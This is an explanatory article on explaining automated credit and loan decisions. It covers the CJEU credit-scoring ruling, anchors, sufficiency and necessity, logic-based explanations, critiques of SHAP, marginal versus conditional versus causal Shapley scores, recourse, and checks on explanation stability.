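European Union law requires more explanation of how a system used the applicant's data. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. The customer asked how the assessment worked. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* traces this right to Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles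 people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court presented it as one suitable way to be transparent, not a requirement. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. A list of factors alone, which US law permits, would probably also be insufficient because it doesn't show how the company used them.

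A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved. The Austrian court must decide the customer's dispute in line with the judgment, which also binds other national courts facing a similar question.

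## Finding conditions that guarantee a decision

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with a credit score below 650. An applicant with a score of 640 would still be refused if they asked for a smaller loan. A score below 650 is a sufficient condition for refusal because it guarantees that decision whatever the values of the other features. Counterfactual explanations instead describe changes that would reverse a decision. Applicants can use sufficient conditions to rule out pointless changes, and auditors can use them to check whether the features that guarantee a decision should do so.

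### Rules that nearly always hold

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, found a rule much like this one in a model of 400 decision trees, trained on Lending Club data to predict which loans would go bad. The three had introduced LIME two years earlier. An anchor is an if-then rule that fits the input being explained and under which the model almost always gives the same output. Two numbers describe a rule A for an input x and a model f:

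precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z )

coverage(A) = P( A holds for z )

Here z is an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution. For a loan file, the procedure keeps the features in the rule within the rule's limits and takes the values of the other features from real rows of data. For a text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with similar words of the same part of speech. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. If several rules qualify, the one with the widest coverage is best.

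There are too many possible rules to try them all, so the simplest version of the search builds a rule one condition at a time.

1. Start with the empty rule, which holds for every input.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding to the rule, in turn, each condition that is true of the input.
3. Run the model on sampled inputs to find the candidate with the highest precision.
4. Stop if that candidate reaches τ with enough confidence. Otherwise go back to step 2 with it.

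The third step could waste many runs on poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat it as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each round samples only the candidate with the best average so far and the rival that could still turn out to be better. The search stops when the first candidate's lowest plausible precision exceeds the rival's highest, to within a small tolerance.

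The lending rule "A1 and A2", which approves applicants with both a job and a home, illustrates the search. Suppose an applicant has a job, a home and a long credit history, and all eight combinations of these features are equally common. The empty rule has a precision of 25%, because the bank approves two of the eight combinations. Adding either the job or the home raises precision to 50%, while adding the credit history leaves it at 25%. The job and the home together reach 100%, with a coverage of 25%. For the fragile rule, where any single change loses the loan, precision never rises above 50% until the anchor includes all three features. The anchor then covers only people who share all three of her feature values.

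Unlike a LIME score, an anchor shows which other inputs it applies to. In one film review, LIME gave the word "not" a positive score because the review said "not bad". A reader might wrongly apply that score to a review that says "not good". The anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", so it applies only to texts that contain both words. Ribeiro and colleagues designed anchors to help people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, and tested whether they do in a user study.

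Some anchors exposed faults in the models. When a system answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the anchor for the answer "dog" was the word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture. Another anchor showed that a model of reoffending predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Race and sex appear explicitly in that rule, whereas in the admissions example of Kumar and colleagues, SHAP gave a score of zero to a feature that decided the result.

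The 95% refers to the sampled inputs, so it depends on who is in the sample. If a bank refuses 96% of applicants, a rule with no conditions has a precision of 0.96 for any refusal, and it satisfies the definition of an anchor without explaining anything. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this by training their tabular models on balanced data. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to cut continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that it may find no rule if the required precision is too strict. The institute also lists the need for many samples as a limit. Even a rule without exceptions has to hold for 59 samples in a row before an ordinary binomial test shows, at the 95% level, that its precision is above 0.95.

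### Grading sufficiency and necessity

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, put anchors, counterfactuals and Shapley values into one framework. They grade a condition c for an outcome y by two probabilities:

sufficiency = P( outcome y, given c )

necessity = P( c, given outcome y )

The first is the precision of an anchor. The second is the share of all cases with that outcome that meet the condition. Their slides include a worked example with an invented table of 100 loan applications.

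| | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Refused | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Having a degree is only 10% sufficient for approval (5 of the 50 people with a degree were approved) and about 33% necessary (5 of the 15 people approved had one). Lacking a degree is 80% sufficient for refusal (40 of 50), and Watson and colleagues conclude that it may be sufficient for refusal although a degree is not necessary for approval. But the overall refusal rate in this table is higher, at 85%, and the rate for people with a degree is higher still, at 90%. A probability of sufficiency therefore means little unless it is compared with the overall rate.

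The framework also describes SHAP in terms of sufficiency. When the output is a yes-or-no decision, the value v(S) in the Shapley formula is the probability that the features in S are sufficient for that decision. The precisions in the anchor search above are examples of v(S). Knowing about the job raises the probability of approval from 25% to 50% if it comes first, and from 50% to 100% if it comes after the home, so the job's Shapley value is the average gain, 37.5 points. SHAP averages over all sets, including those that are far from guaranteeing the decision. Watson and colleagues prefer to look for the particular sets whose probability reaches a threshold. Their algorithm, LENS, tests conditions in the user's order of preference and skips any that a simpler successful condition already covers.

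LENS then reports how necessary the successful conditions are as a group. A stricter threshold leaves fewer conditions, which account for fewer of the cases. In the slides, Watson and colleagues say that LENS gave more informative explanations than SHAP for the same number of features, and counterfactuals that required smaller changes than DiCE's on average. They concede that LENS prioritizes completeness over speed.

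*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) argues that sufficiency and necessity each give an incomplete answer alone. It also tested common explanation methods and found that many do not reliably identify features that are necessary or sufficient.

### Conditions that hold for every input

Logic-based explanations allow no exceptions. Let v be the input to explain. A set X of features is sufficient if

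for every possible input x: if x agrees with v on all features in X, then f(x) = f(v)

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if one removes any feature from it. For a numerical output, the user can treat results as equal when they differ by no more than δ. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the output while all the others stay fixed, and removing any feature from the set makes this impossible. It resembles the counterfactual explanations of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, except that the changed features may take any possible value instead of one replacement value each.

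Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. Guaranteeing an approval requires fixing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because leaving all the features in one of them free to change could overturn the approval. The smallest sets of features that meet this requirement are exactly the abductive explanations. Likewise, the smallest sets that contain at least one feature from every abductive explanation are exactly the contrastive explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) surveys the methods that use this duality to list all explanations of an output.

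Two of the lending rules described earlier have the same Shapley values, 2/3 for the job and 1/6 each for the home and the credit history. But for the applicant who has all three, the conditions that guarantee the decision differ between the two rules.

| Rule | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A job, or both a home and a credit history | {job}; {home, history} | {job, home}; {job, history} |
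| A job, plus either a home or a credit history | {job, home}; {job, history} | {job}; {home, history} |

Swapping "and" and "or" in a rule exchanges the two columns. For the 18 rules in which no feature hurts an applicant, the list of abductive explanations describes the whole rule, so no two rules share a list. The Shapley values gave only ten different lists for the same 18 rules.

### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

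*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) begins its case against SHAP with a model that has two features, each 0 or 1.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, so {x1} is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive one, since changing x2 alone does not change the output. A feature is relevant if it occurs in some abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant.

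To compute the SHAP scores, we treat all four inputs as equally likely. The average output is then 0.75 when nothing is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known.

| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x2, x1 | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | 0.25 |

The feature that determines the output gets a score of zero, while the one that makes no difference to it gets the entire attribution. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. They think researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many papers that rely on SHAP.

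To answer the objection that the example needs a model with only a few possible outputs, they and their colleagues built versions with continuous features, including one whose output never jumps and is limited in steepness. In each version, x1 again fixes the output but scores zero, while x2 gets a nonzero score without fixing the output. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows that if the outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, then x1 scores 0 and x2 scores α, for any nonzero α. The table above is the case α = 1/4. Someone could therefore make x2's score as large as they liked by changing only the model's outputs for inputs whose x1 value differs from that of the input being explained.

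### Whether the scores are wrong

The scores are arithmetically correct. They add up to 0.25, the amount by which the output exceeds the average. Learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. Learning that x1 is 1 raises it by 0.25 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x2 is already known, so the two effects cancel. SHAP scores explain how this output came to differ from the average, whereas the critics ask what keeps the output at 1.

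A different baseline changes the result. Against the single input (0, 1), which differs from (1, 1) only in x1, the scores are −0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. Against (0, 0), they are 0.5 and 1. Marques-Silva and colleagues consider single-input baselines inadequate too, and the result for (0, 0), where x2 scores higher than x1, supports their view.

Suppose the model outputs a at (0, 0) and b at (0, 1), and still outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. Then x1 scores (4 − a − 3b)/8 and x2 scores (b − a)/8. For x1 to score exactly zero, a + 3b must equal 4, which would be a coincidence in practice. But the wrong feature, x2, gets the larger score in absolute size whenever a and b lie on opposite sides of 1 and a is further from 1 than b. If a − 1 and b − 1 were drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, symmetric about zero, this would happen in a quarter of models.

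The reversal can happen only when the model has outputs both above and below the one being explained. Suppose SHAP instead scores whether the output is 1, a yes-or-no question. The average is then 0.5. Learning x1 raises it to 1, whether before or after learning x2, and learning x2 never changes it. So x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0, which is the ranking the critics want. In general, a feature that guarantees a decision by itself raises the probability of that decision to 1, and no other feature can raise it higher, so its score is at least as high as any other. This is another reason to score the decision when that is what needs explaining.

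Scoring the decision doesn't remove every disagreement. Suppose the rule is "a job or a home", all combinations of the two are equally likely, and an applicant has a job but no home. The job alone guarantees approval, so the missing home is irrelevant. SHAP still gives it a score of −0.125, because people without a home get approved less often. A reader who wants to know what counted against the applicant would find that score informative, but the critics would call it misleading.

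Their complaint is strongest against a common way of reading the scores. Early work on Shapley values for explaining models took a score of zero to mean that a feature made no contribution, and anyone who reads a zero that way will overlook x1. The example shows that this reading is wrong, but the scores are still valid as a division of 0.25.

### The corrected scores

The critics themselves no longer blame Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the flaws to the game to which SHAP applies it, in other words to the choice of v(S) as an average output. They propose another game:

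v(S) = 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output, and 0 otherwise

Corrected scores are based on the voting power measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, which counts how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature's corrected score is the share of all possible feature orderings in which adding that feature to the ones before it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

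In the two-feature model, v is 0 for the empty set and {x2}, and 1 for {x1} and {x1, x2}. Whichever feature is added first, the set becomes sufficient when x1 is added, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. Under this game, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Relabeling the outputs doesn't change the scores, so the method also works for categories with no numerical order, where an average output is meaningless.

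However, the corrected scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. They are also still one number per feature. For both "A1 or A2" and "A1 and A2" they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. The correction does fix misleading zeros. In the fragile rule, each feature now gets a third, whereas credit history previously got zero. But for the 18 rules in which no feature ever hurts, the scores of the applicant with all three features don't change, so they distinguish no more of these rules than before.

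### How far the two rankings differ

Marques-Silva and colleagues wrote a program called nuSHAP to estimate the corrected scores. They compared its rankings with those of the SHAP software on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, they gave nuSHAP the same altered inputs that SHAP had used.

They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, which compares two lists from the top down. With their settings it is

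overlap = Σ for k from 1 to 5 of 0.5ᵏ · (number of features shared by the two top-k lists) / k

so the first place counts for half and the lower places for less and less. The table gives their average for SHAP scores ranked by absolute size. The last column is the average that two random rankings of the same features would reach under this formula.

| Dataset | Features | Model | Overlap | Random rankings |
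|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 14 | logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | 6 | logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | 4 | decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | decision tree | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | 42 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| spectf | 44 | nearest neighbours | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | 166 | boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 |
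| coil2000 | 85 | boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | 180 | boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two programs' feature rankings agree more than random rankings would on all ten tabular datasets, so Marques-Silva and colleagues go too far in concluding that there is essentially no correlation between the two sets of scores. The rankings still differ a great deal, and on most of the larger datasets a reader would get different top features from the two programs.

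They also find it surprising that the overlap never reached 1. When the formula is summed over five places, even identical lists score only 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, and for iris, which has four features, they score 0.94. The highest values they report are 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two programs probably agreed completely on some inputs.

A deeper problem is that the comparison counts every departure from the corrected scores as an error in SHAP. It therefore measures how much two definitions of importance differ, but can't show which one serves a user better. Létoffé and colleagues present the same overlaps and running times again in 2026, so the later results aren't a second test.

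In these experiments, nuSHAP doesn't establish sufficiency for the model either. It calls a set of features sufficient if no input in the sample shares the applicant's values for those features but gets a different output. A set can pass just because the sample contains no counterexample, and the MNIST sample had only about 2,930 images of 784 pixels each. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the data but may not match the model. The method's advantage is speed. It took 49 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, and 1.9 seconds on the adult dataset, compared with 3.4, though SHAP was faster on the smallest datasets.

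### What a guarantee costs

They relied on samples rather than proof because proving sufficiency takes a lot of computation. To find one abductive explanation, a program starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it checks whether any input could now produce a different output, and if so, it fixes that feature again. In the two-feature model, freeing x1 allows an output of 3/2, so the program fixes x1 again. Freeing x2 can't change the output, so the explanation contains only x1.

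Finding a set of conditions that guarantees a decision takes one check per feature, but each check must cover every possible input. Computing the corrected SHAP scores takes far more checks. Marques-Silva and colleagues set a maximum error of 0.0015 with 98.5% confidence. By the usual normal approximation, meeting that limit can take about 650,000 random orders of the features. They think exact reasoning about the model is unlikely to scale to large models and datasets.

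How hard one check is depends on the type of model, and Marques-Silva describes roughly three levels of difficulty.

- For decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotone models, algorithms find an explanation in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the model.
- For decision lists, random forests and boosted trees, the problem is hard in theory but manageable in practice. Researchers translate the model into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If it finds no input that keeps the fixed features and changes the output, the set is sufficient.
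- For neural networks of medium or large size, finding explanations has been a challenge since the first attempts in 2019.

One way around the last obstacle is to use distance-restricted explanations, which guarantee the output only for inputs within a certain distance of the one being explained. Existing tools that check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's output can then be used to find these explanations. Marques-Silva reports that this has made it possible to explain much more complex networks. An applicant would need to know the distance to use the guarantee.

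Marques-Silva concedes that abductive explanations sometimes contain far more features than a person can take in. Probabilistic versions are shorter because they allow a small chance of a different output, which makes them similar to anchors. An abductive explanation can also be shorter than the obvious explanation of a decision tree's output, which is the path the applicant followed through the tree. That path may contain any number of features that the decision didn't need, and an abductive explanation leaves them out.

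In its basic form, such an explanation fixes each feature at the applicant's exact value, so one that includes an income of $32,000 does not apply to a person who earns $31,900. Inflated explanations replace the single value with a set of values for which the guarantee still holds. Finding one is no harder in principle than finding a basic explanation.

The last drawback is that the guarantee must cover every possible input, including unrealistic ones. Fernández-Loría and colleagues used only Lending Club loans that ran for three years at 13% interest, and for these the amount almost determines the monthly instalment. A solver that isn't given this constraint will consider a loan of $28,000 with an instalment of $10. If that combination would change the decision, the explanation has to include the instalment as well as the amount, just to exclude a case that wouldn't occur. Marques-Silva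 points to work that infers such constraints from data and then searches only among the inputs that satisfy them.

Constraints can also change which features are relevant. Suppose x1 and x2 in the two-feature model are always equal, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. Fixing x2 at 1 now guarantees an output of 1, as fixing x1 at 1 does, and the corrected scores become 0.5 each. The constraint has made x2 sufficient, when it was irrelevant before, without any change to the model.

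## Deciding whether a score describes the model, the data or the world

When two features always move together, their SHAP scores depend on how the method fills in the features it treats as absent. Suppose a model scores loan applicants by returning their savings, x1, and ignores their income, x2. Suppose also that the ratio of savings to income is the same for everyone, so on a common scale x2 always equals x1. Both average 0 among past applicants. For the applicant who wants an explanation, both equal 1, so the model returns 1.

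The two ways of computing v(S), the average output for a set S of known features, give different scores here. Conditional scores use Lundberg and Lee's definition, which averages only over past applicants who share the known values. Marginal scores use their shortcut, which fills in the absent features regardless of the known values.

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
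| none | 0 | 0 |
| savings | 1 | 1 |
| income | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for savings** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score for income** | 0 | 0.5 |

The two versions differ only when income alone is known. The marginal version then draws savings from the whole file, where they average 0. The conditional version sets savings to 1 because income is 1, so income gets the whole point if it is added first and nothing if it is added second.

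Marginal scores measure how much the output depends on the number in each field of the form, while conditional scores measure how much learning a fact about the applicant changes the expected output. Someone who learns only her income can predict the output perfectly, even though the model doesn't use income. Many papers call marginal scores "interventional" and conditional scores "observational".

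### The case for marginal scores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is correct and their definition is wrong. They use almost the same example, with an average of one half, where the conditional version gives a feature the model ignores a score of 0.25.

They distinguish a fact about the applicant, such as her income, from the number in the program's income field. The two normally match, but an experimenter can type any number into one field and leave the others alone, and the program's output depends only on what the fields contain. Filling in the absent features without regard to the known ones describes this experiment exactly. It requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output.

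The Shapley axioms don't resolve the dispute. The zero-score property applies to v(S), and in the conditional version, learning the income changes v(S). As Janzing and colleagues point out, a score of 0.5 for an ignored feature therefore breaks no axiom.

They also tested both versions on linear models, including models trained on smartphone movement data, and found smaller errors for marginal scores. This evidence is weak because they took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average, which is the marginal score by definition.

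### Problems with both versions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the two versions a catch-22. Conditional scores require a second model to describe how the features relate to each other, and that model can be wrong. It must supply a separate conditional distribution for each set of known features.

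Conditional scores also depend on how often the file repeats the same information. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which average 0 and both equal 1 for this applicant. Each scores 0.5. If someone adds C, an exact copy of B, A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. A gets the whole point whenever B or C comes before it, which happens in four of the six possible orders. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula and give a fairness example. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two audits of the same model would report different numbers if only one included C.

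Marginal scores have the opposite problem, because they require running the model on applicants who could not exist. In the savings example, all four models below return the same output for every real applicant.

| Model | Marginal scores (savings, income) | Conditional scores (savings, income) |
|---|---|---|
| savings | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| income | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
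| 6 × savings − 5 × income | 6, −5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The conditional scores are the same for all these models because they use only outputs for combinations that occur. The marginal scores vary between the models, but the 6 and the −5 describe how the last model would treat people whose savings and income differ, and no such people exist.

A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates. Kernel SHAP's scores made these models look fair.

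### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither version is right in general and that having two versions is not a flaw in Shapley values. Marginal scores are true to the model, so they suit an applicant who wants to know why the bank's program refused her. A scientist studying the process that produced the data, rather than a particular model of it, would want conditional scores, which are true to the data.

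They tested the first claim on Lending Club loans with a logistic regression. For each applicant, they ranked the features by score and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used the marginal ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the marginal score equals the change from replacing a feature with its average.

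The second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes and some random noise, then fitted a Lasso, which tends to keep only a few of any group of correlated genes. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores worked about as well when the researchers instead fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours. With either method, the genes identified are candidates for laboratory testing, because a gene with no effect of its own can receive credit if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

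Conditional scores can also cover features outside the model. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in a US health survey of 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received some of the credit, although the model didn't use it. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether a model depends indirectly on a protected feature it omits. Chen and colleagues note that a plain analysis of correlations can also detect proxies for a protected feature.

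Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial and compares both versions on US census data. Users also have to check which version their software computes. Kernel SHAP computes marginal scores. TreeSHAP, the fast method for models built from decision trees, originally estimated conditional averages from the trees, and its developers later added the marginal version.

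### If the applicant's income rises

Neither the marginal nor the conditional score shows what would happen to the applicant's result if her income actually rose. That depends on why income and savings move together. If people save part of what they earn, her savings will grow and the model's output will rise. If the income is interest on the savings, or if both come from family wealth, extra income from another source may leave her savings, and therefore the output, unchanged. All three situations can produce the same data on past applicants, and therefore the same scores.

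Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that their causal claim concerns only the program as a technical system. They leave open how the features affect one another outside the computer.

Whether a higher income would make her less likely to default is a separate question. For example, the model might rely on savings because careful people tend to have them. A gift of money would then lower her predicted risk without making her more careful, so a correct account of how her prediction would change could still be wrong about whether she would repay.

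### Scores from a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to the things it directly affects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use such a graph to redefine the average output:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The do-operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the features in S to the applicant's values instead of just observing them. This changes anything those features affect, but not their own causes. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same.

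In 2019, Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep conditional averages but use the causal graph to count only the feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

The table applies all four methods to the savings example. Each cell gives the score for savings, then the score for income.

| Why income and savings move together | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
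|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income raises savings | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Savings raise income | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Family wealth raises both | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Each raises the other | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

In the first row, setting income to 1 also changes savings to 1, so income gets a causal score of 0.5. Heskes and colleagues can split each causal score into a direct and an indirect effect, and all of income's score is indirect because income acts through savings. The asymmetric method gives income the entire point because income comes first. In the third row, it gives income half a point even though changing income would have no effect, because conditional averages don't distinguish a shared cause from mutual influence.

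Heskes and colleagues also tried the methods on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 °C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores attributed both predictions to temperature in nearly the same way, although 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season, while causal scores put weight on both season and temperature.

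Because a complete causal model is rarely available, users of their method only have to sort the features into groups, with causes before effects, and state for each group whether its members influence one another or share a hidden cause. In the bicycle example, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The method also has to estimate how the features vary together, and Heskes and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution for this. This estimation can make causal scores much slower to compute than marginal ones.

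Asymmetric scores can be very sensitive to the feature order the user supplies. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent on/off features is on. When the output is 1, both features score 0.25. If the user declares that the first feature comes before the second but doesn't affect it, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 0.5, while the causal scores don't change.

### Whether the format or the missing knowledge is to blame

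Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, attributes these difficulties to missing causal information, not to the Shapley method. A model and its data contain only correlations, so any explanation based on them alone is likely to have similar problems. Rozenfeld therefore considers the ability to use causal knowledge a major strength of Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues see the same dependence on prior knowledge as a significant limitation, because two users with different beliefs about the causes will get different scores for the same model.

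The table supports Rozenfeld in part. Once someone supplies a graph, a list of two numbers can show whether a change in income would matter, which the marginal and conditional lists could not. But the format loses information. The causal scores are 0.5 and 0.5 whether income raises savings or each raises the other, although a gift of savings would raise income only in the second case. A bank would therefore have to publish its graph along with the scores.

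Rozenfeld also argues that conditional scores are fundamentally flawed because they treat correlation as causation. Rozenfeld's evidence is that they equal the average of the scores for the two possible causal directions. In the savings example, those scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). The arithmetic is right, but every Shapley value for two features is an average over two orders, so the averaging doesn't show that conditional scores assume causation. An analyst can use a conditional score to measure how informative income is about the output without making any causal assumption. The objection applies when someone reads the score as the effect of changing a feature.

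### Recourse that includes side effects

Causal knowledge matters even more for advice on how to get a different decision from a model, known as recourse. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2020 that recourse should recommend actions, using a causal model to work out how each action would affect other features. Ordinary counterfactuals change some features and hold the rest fixed.

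The small lending model used earlier for counterfactuals shows the difference. It approves an applicant if 0.45 × income + 0.1 × savings is at least 0.5. For the applicant with an income of 0.9 and savings of 0.5, the nearest counterfactual was an income of 1.0. If each extra unit of income adds half a unit of savings, she needs an income of only 0.99, because her savings also rise to 0.545. But if a better-paid job means moving to an expensive city, each extra unit of income might reduce her savings by half a unit. An income of 1.0 would then leave her with savings of 0.45 and a score of 0.495, and the bank would refuse her again.

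A causal graph shows that income affects savings, but for this calculation the bank also needs the equations that give the size of the effect for this applicant. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), Karimi and colleagues showed that nobody can guarantee the advice will work unless they know the true equations. They propose that a user who knows only the graph look for actions that succeed with high probability.

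### Checks before relying on a score

An analyst can begin by changing the baseline. The applicant's savings have a marginal score of +1 compared with the average past applicant, but −1 compared with approved applicants, whose savings average 2. Both scores are correct, because the model's output for her is above the general average and below the approved group's average. When changing the baseline changes the score a lot, the analyst has to name the comparison group in the explanation.

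Two features that the model treats alike can get different scores because of the baseline. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. If the first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for 10%, someone with a 2 on both gets scores of 0.1 and 0.9. They consider this sensible because the rarer value contributes more to the distance from the average. Kumar and colleagues add that there may be nobody in the data with the average output, in which case people may not ask why an output differs from it.

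The analyst should also repeat the explanation with new random seeds. Kernel SHAP samples feature sets at random and LIME alters inputs at random, so both can give different scores for the same model and applicant. If a difference between two explanations is no larger than the difference between repeats, the analyst has no reason to interpret it.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, made this comparison while testing a routine step in preparing data. A random forest predicted whether people in the Adult census file earned more than $50,000. Without retraining the model, Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age range, using three, five or ten ranges that were either equally wide or contained roughly equal numbers of people. With three equally wide ranges, for example, everyone under about 41 became 29. Patel explained the predictions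 for the same 120 people each time, producing 3,240 Kernel SHAP and 5,400 LIME explanations, including repeats and supplementary tests.

| Result | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in which age's score changed more than between repeats | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Typical change, as a multiple of the change between repeats | 2.4 to 59 | 0.06 to 3.2 |
| Lowest median rank correlation with the original ranking | 0.979 | 0.986 |
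| Median rank correlation between repeats on unchanged data | 0.997 | 0.944 |

LIME's scores changed by more than they varied between repeats only when age was split into three ranges. Without the repeats, a reader could have mistaken LIME's other changes for effects of the age ranges. Relative to the total size of each explanation's scores, SHAP's changes were 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's, but SHAP's scores varied less between repeats.

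The rankings barely moved, and the top three features typically stayed the same, so someone who read only a shortlist of features would not notice that the size of age's score could differ materially. Checking the predictions would not have revealed this either, because the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while between 45% and 94% had a large change in age's SHAP score with no change of class.

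These results don't show that SHAP was wrong. Patel proves that for Kernel SHAP, using age ranges is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, against a baseline of people with rounded ages. Rounding therefore changes the input, and completeness requires SHAP to distribute any resulting change in output among the features. LIME can absorb that change in its intercept instead. LIME may also have missed a real effect, either because of its noise or because it fits one straight line across several age ranges. The study covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, and it measures stability, so an explainer that always returned the same list would pass.

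A third check is to compare methods and models. Krishna and colleagues' comparison, mentioned earlier, found low agreement among six attribution methods. When two methods disagree, it helps to find out which baseline and altered inputs each one uses, since both sets of scores may be correct answers to different questions. Two methods can also agree without being accurate, because they can share the same unrealistic inputs.

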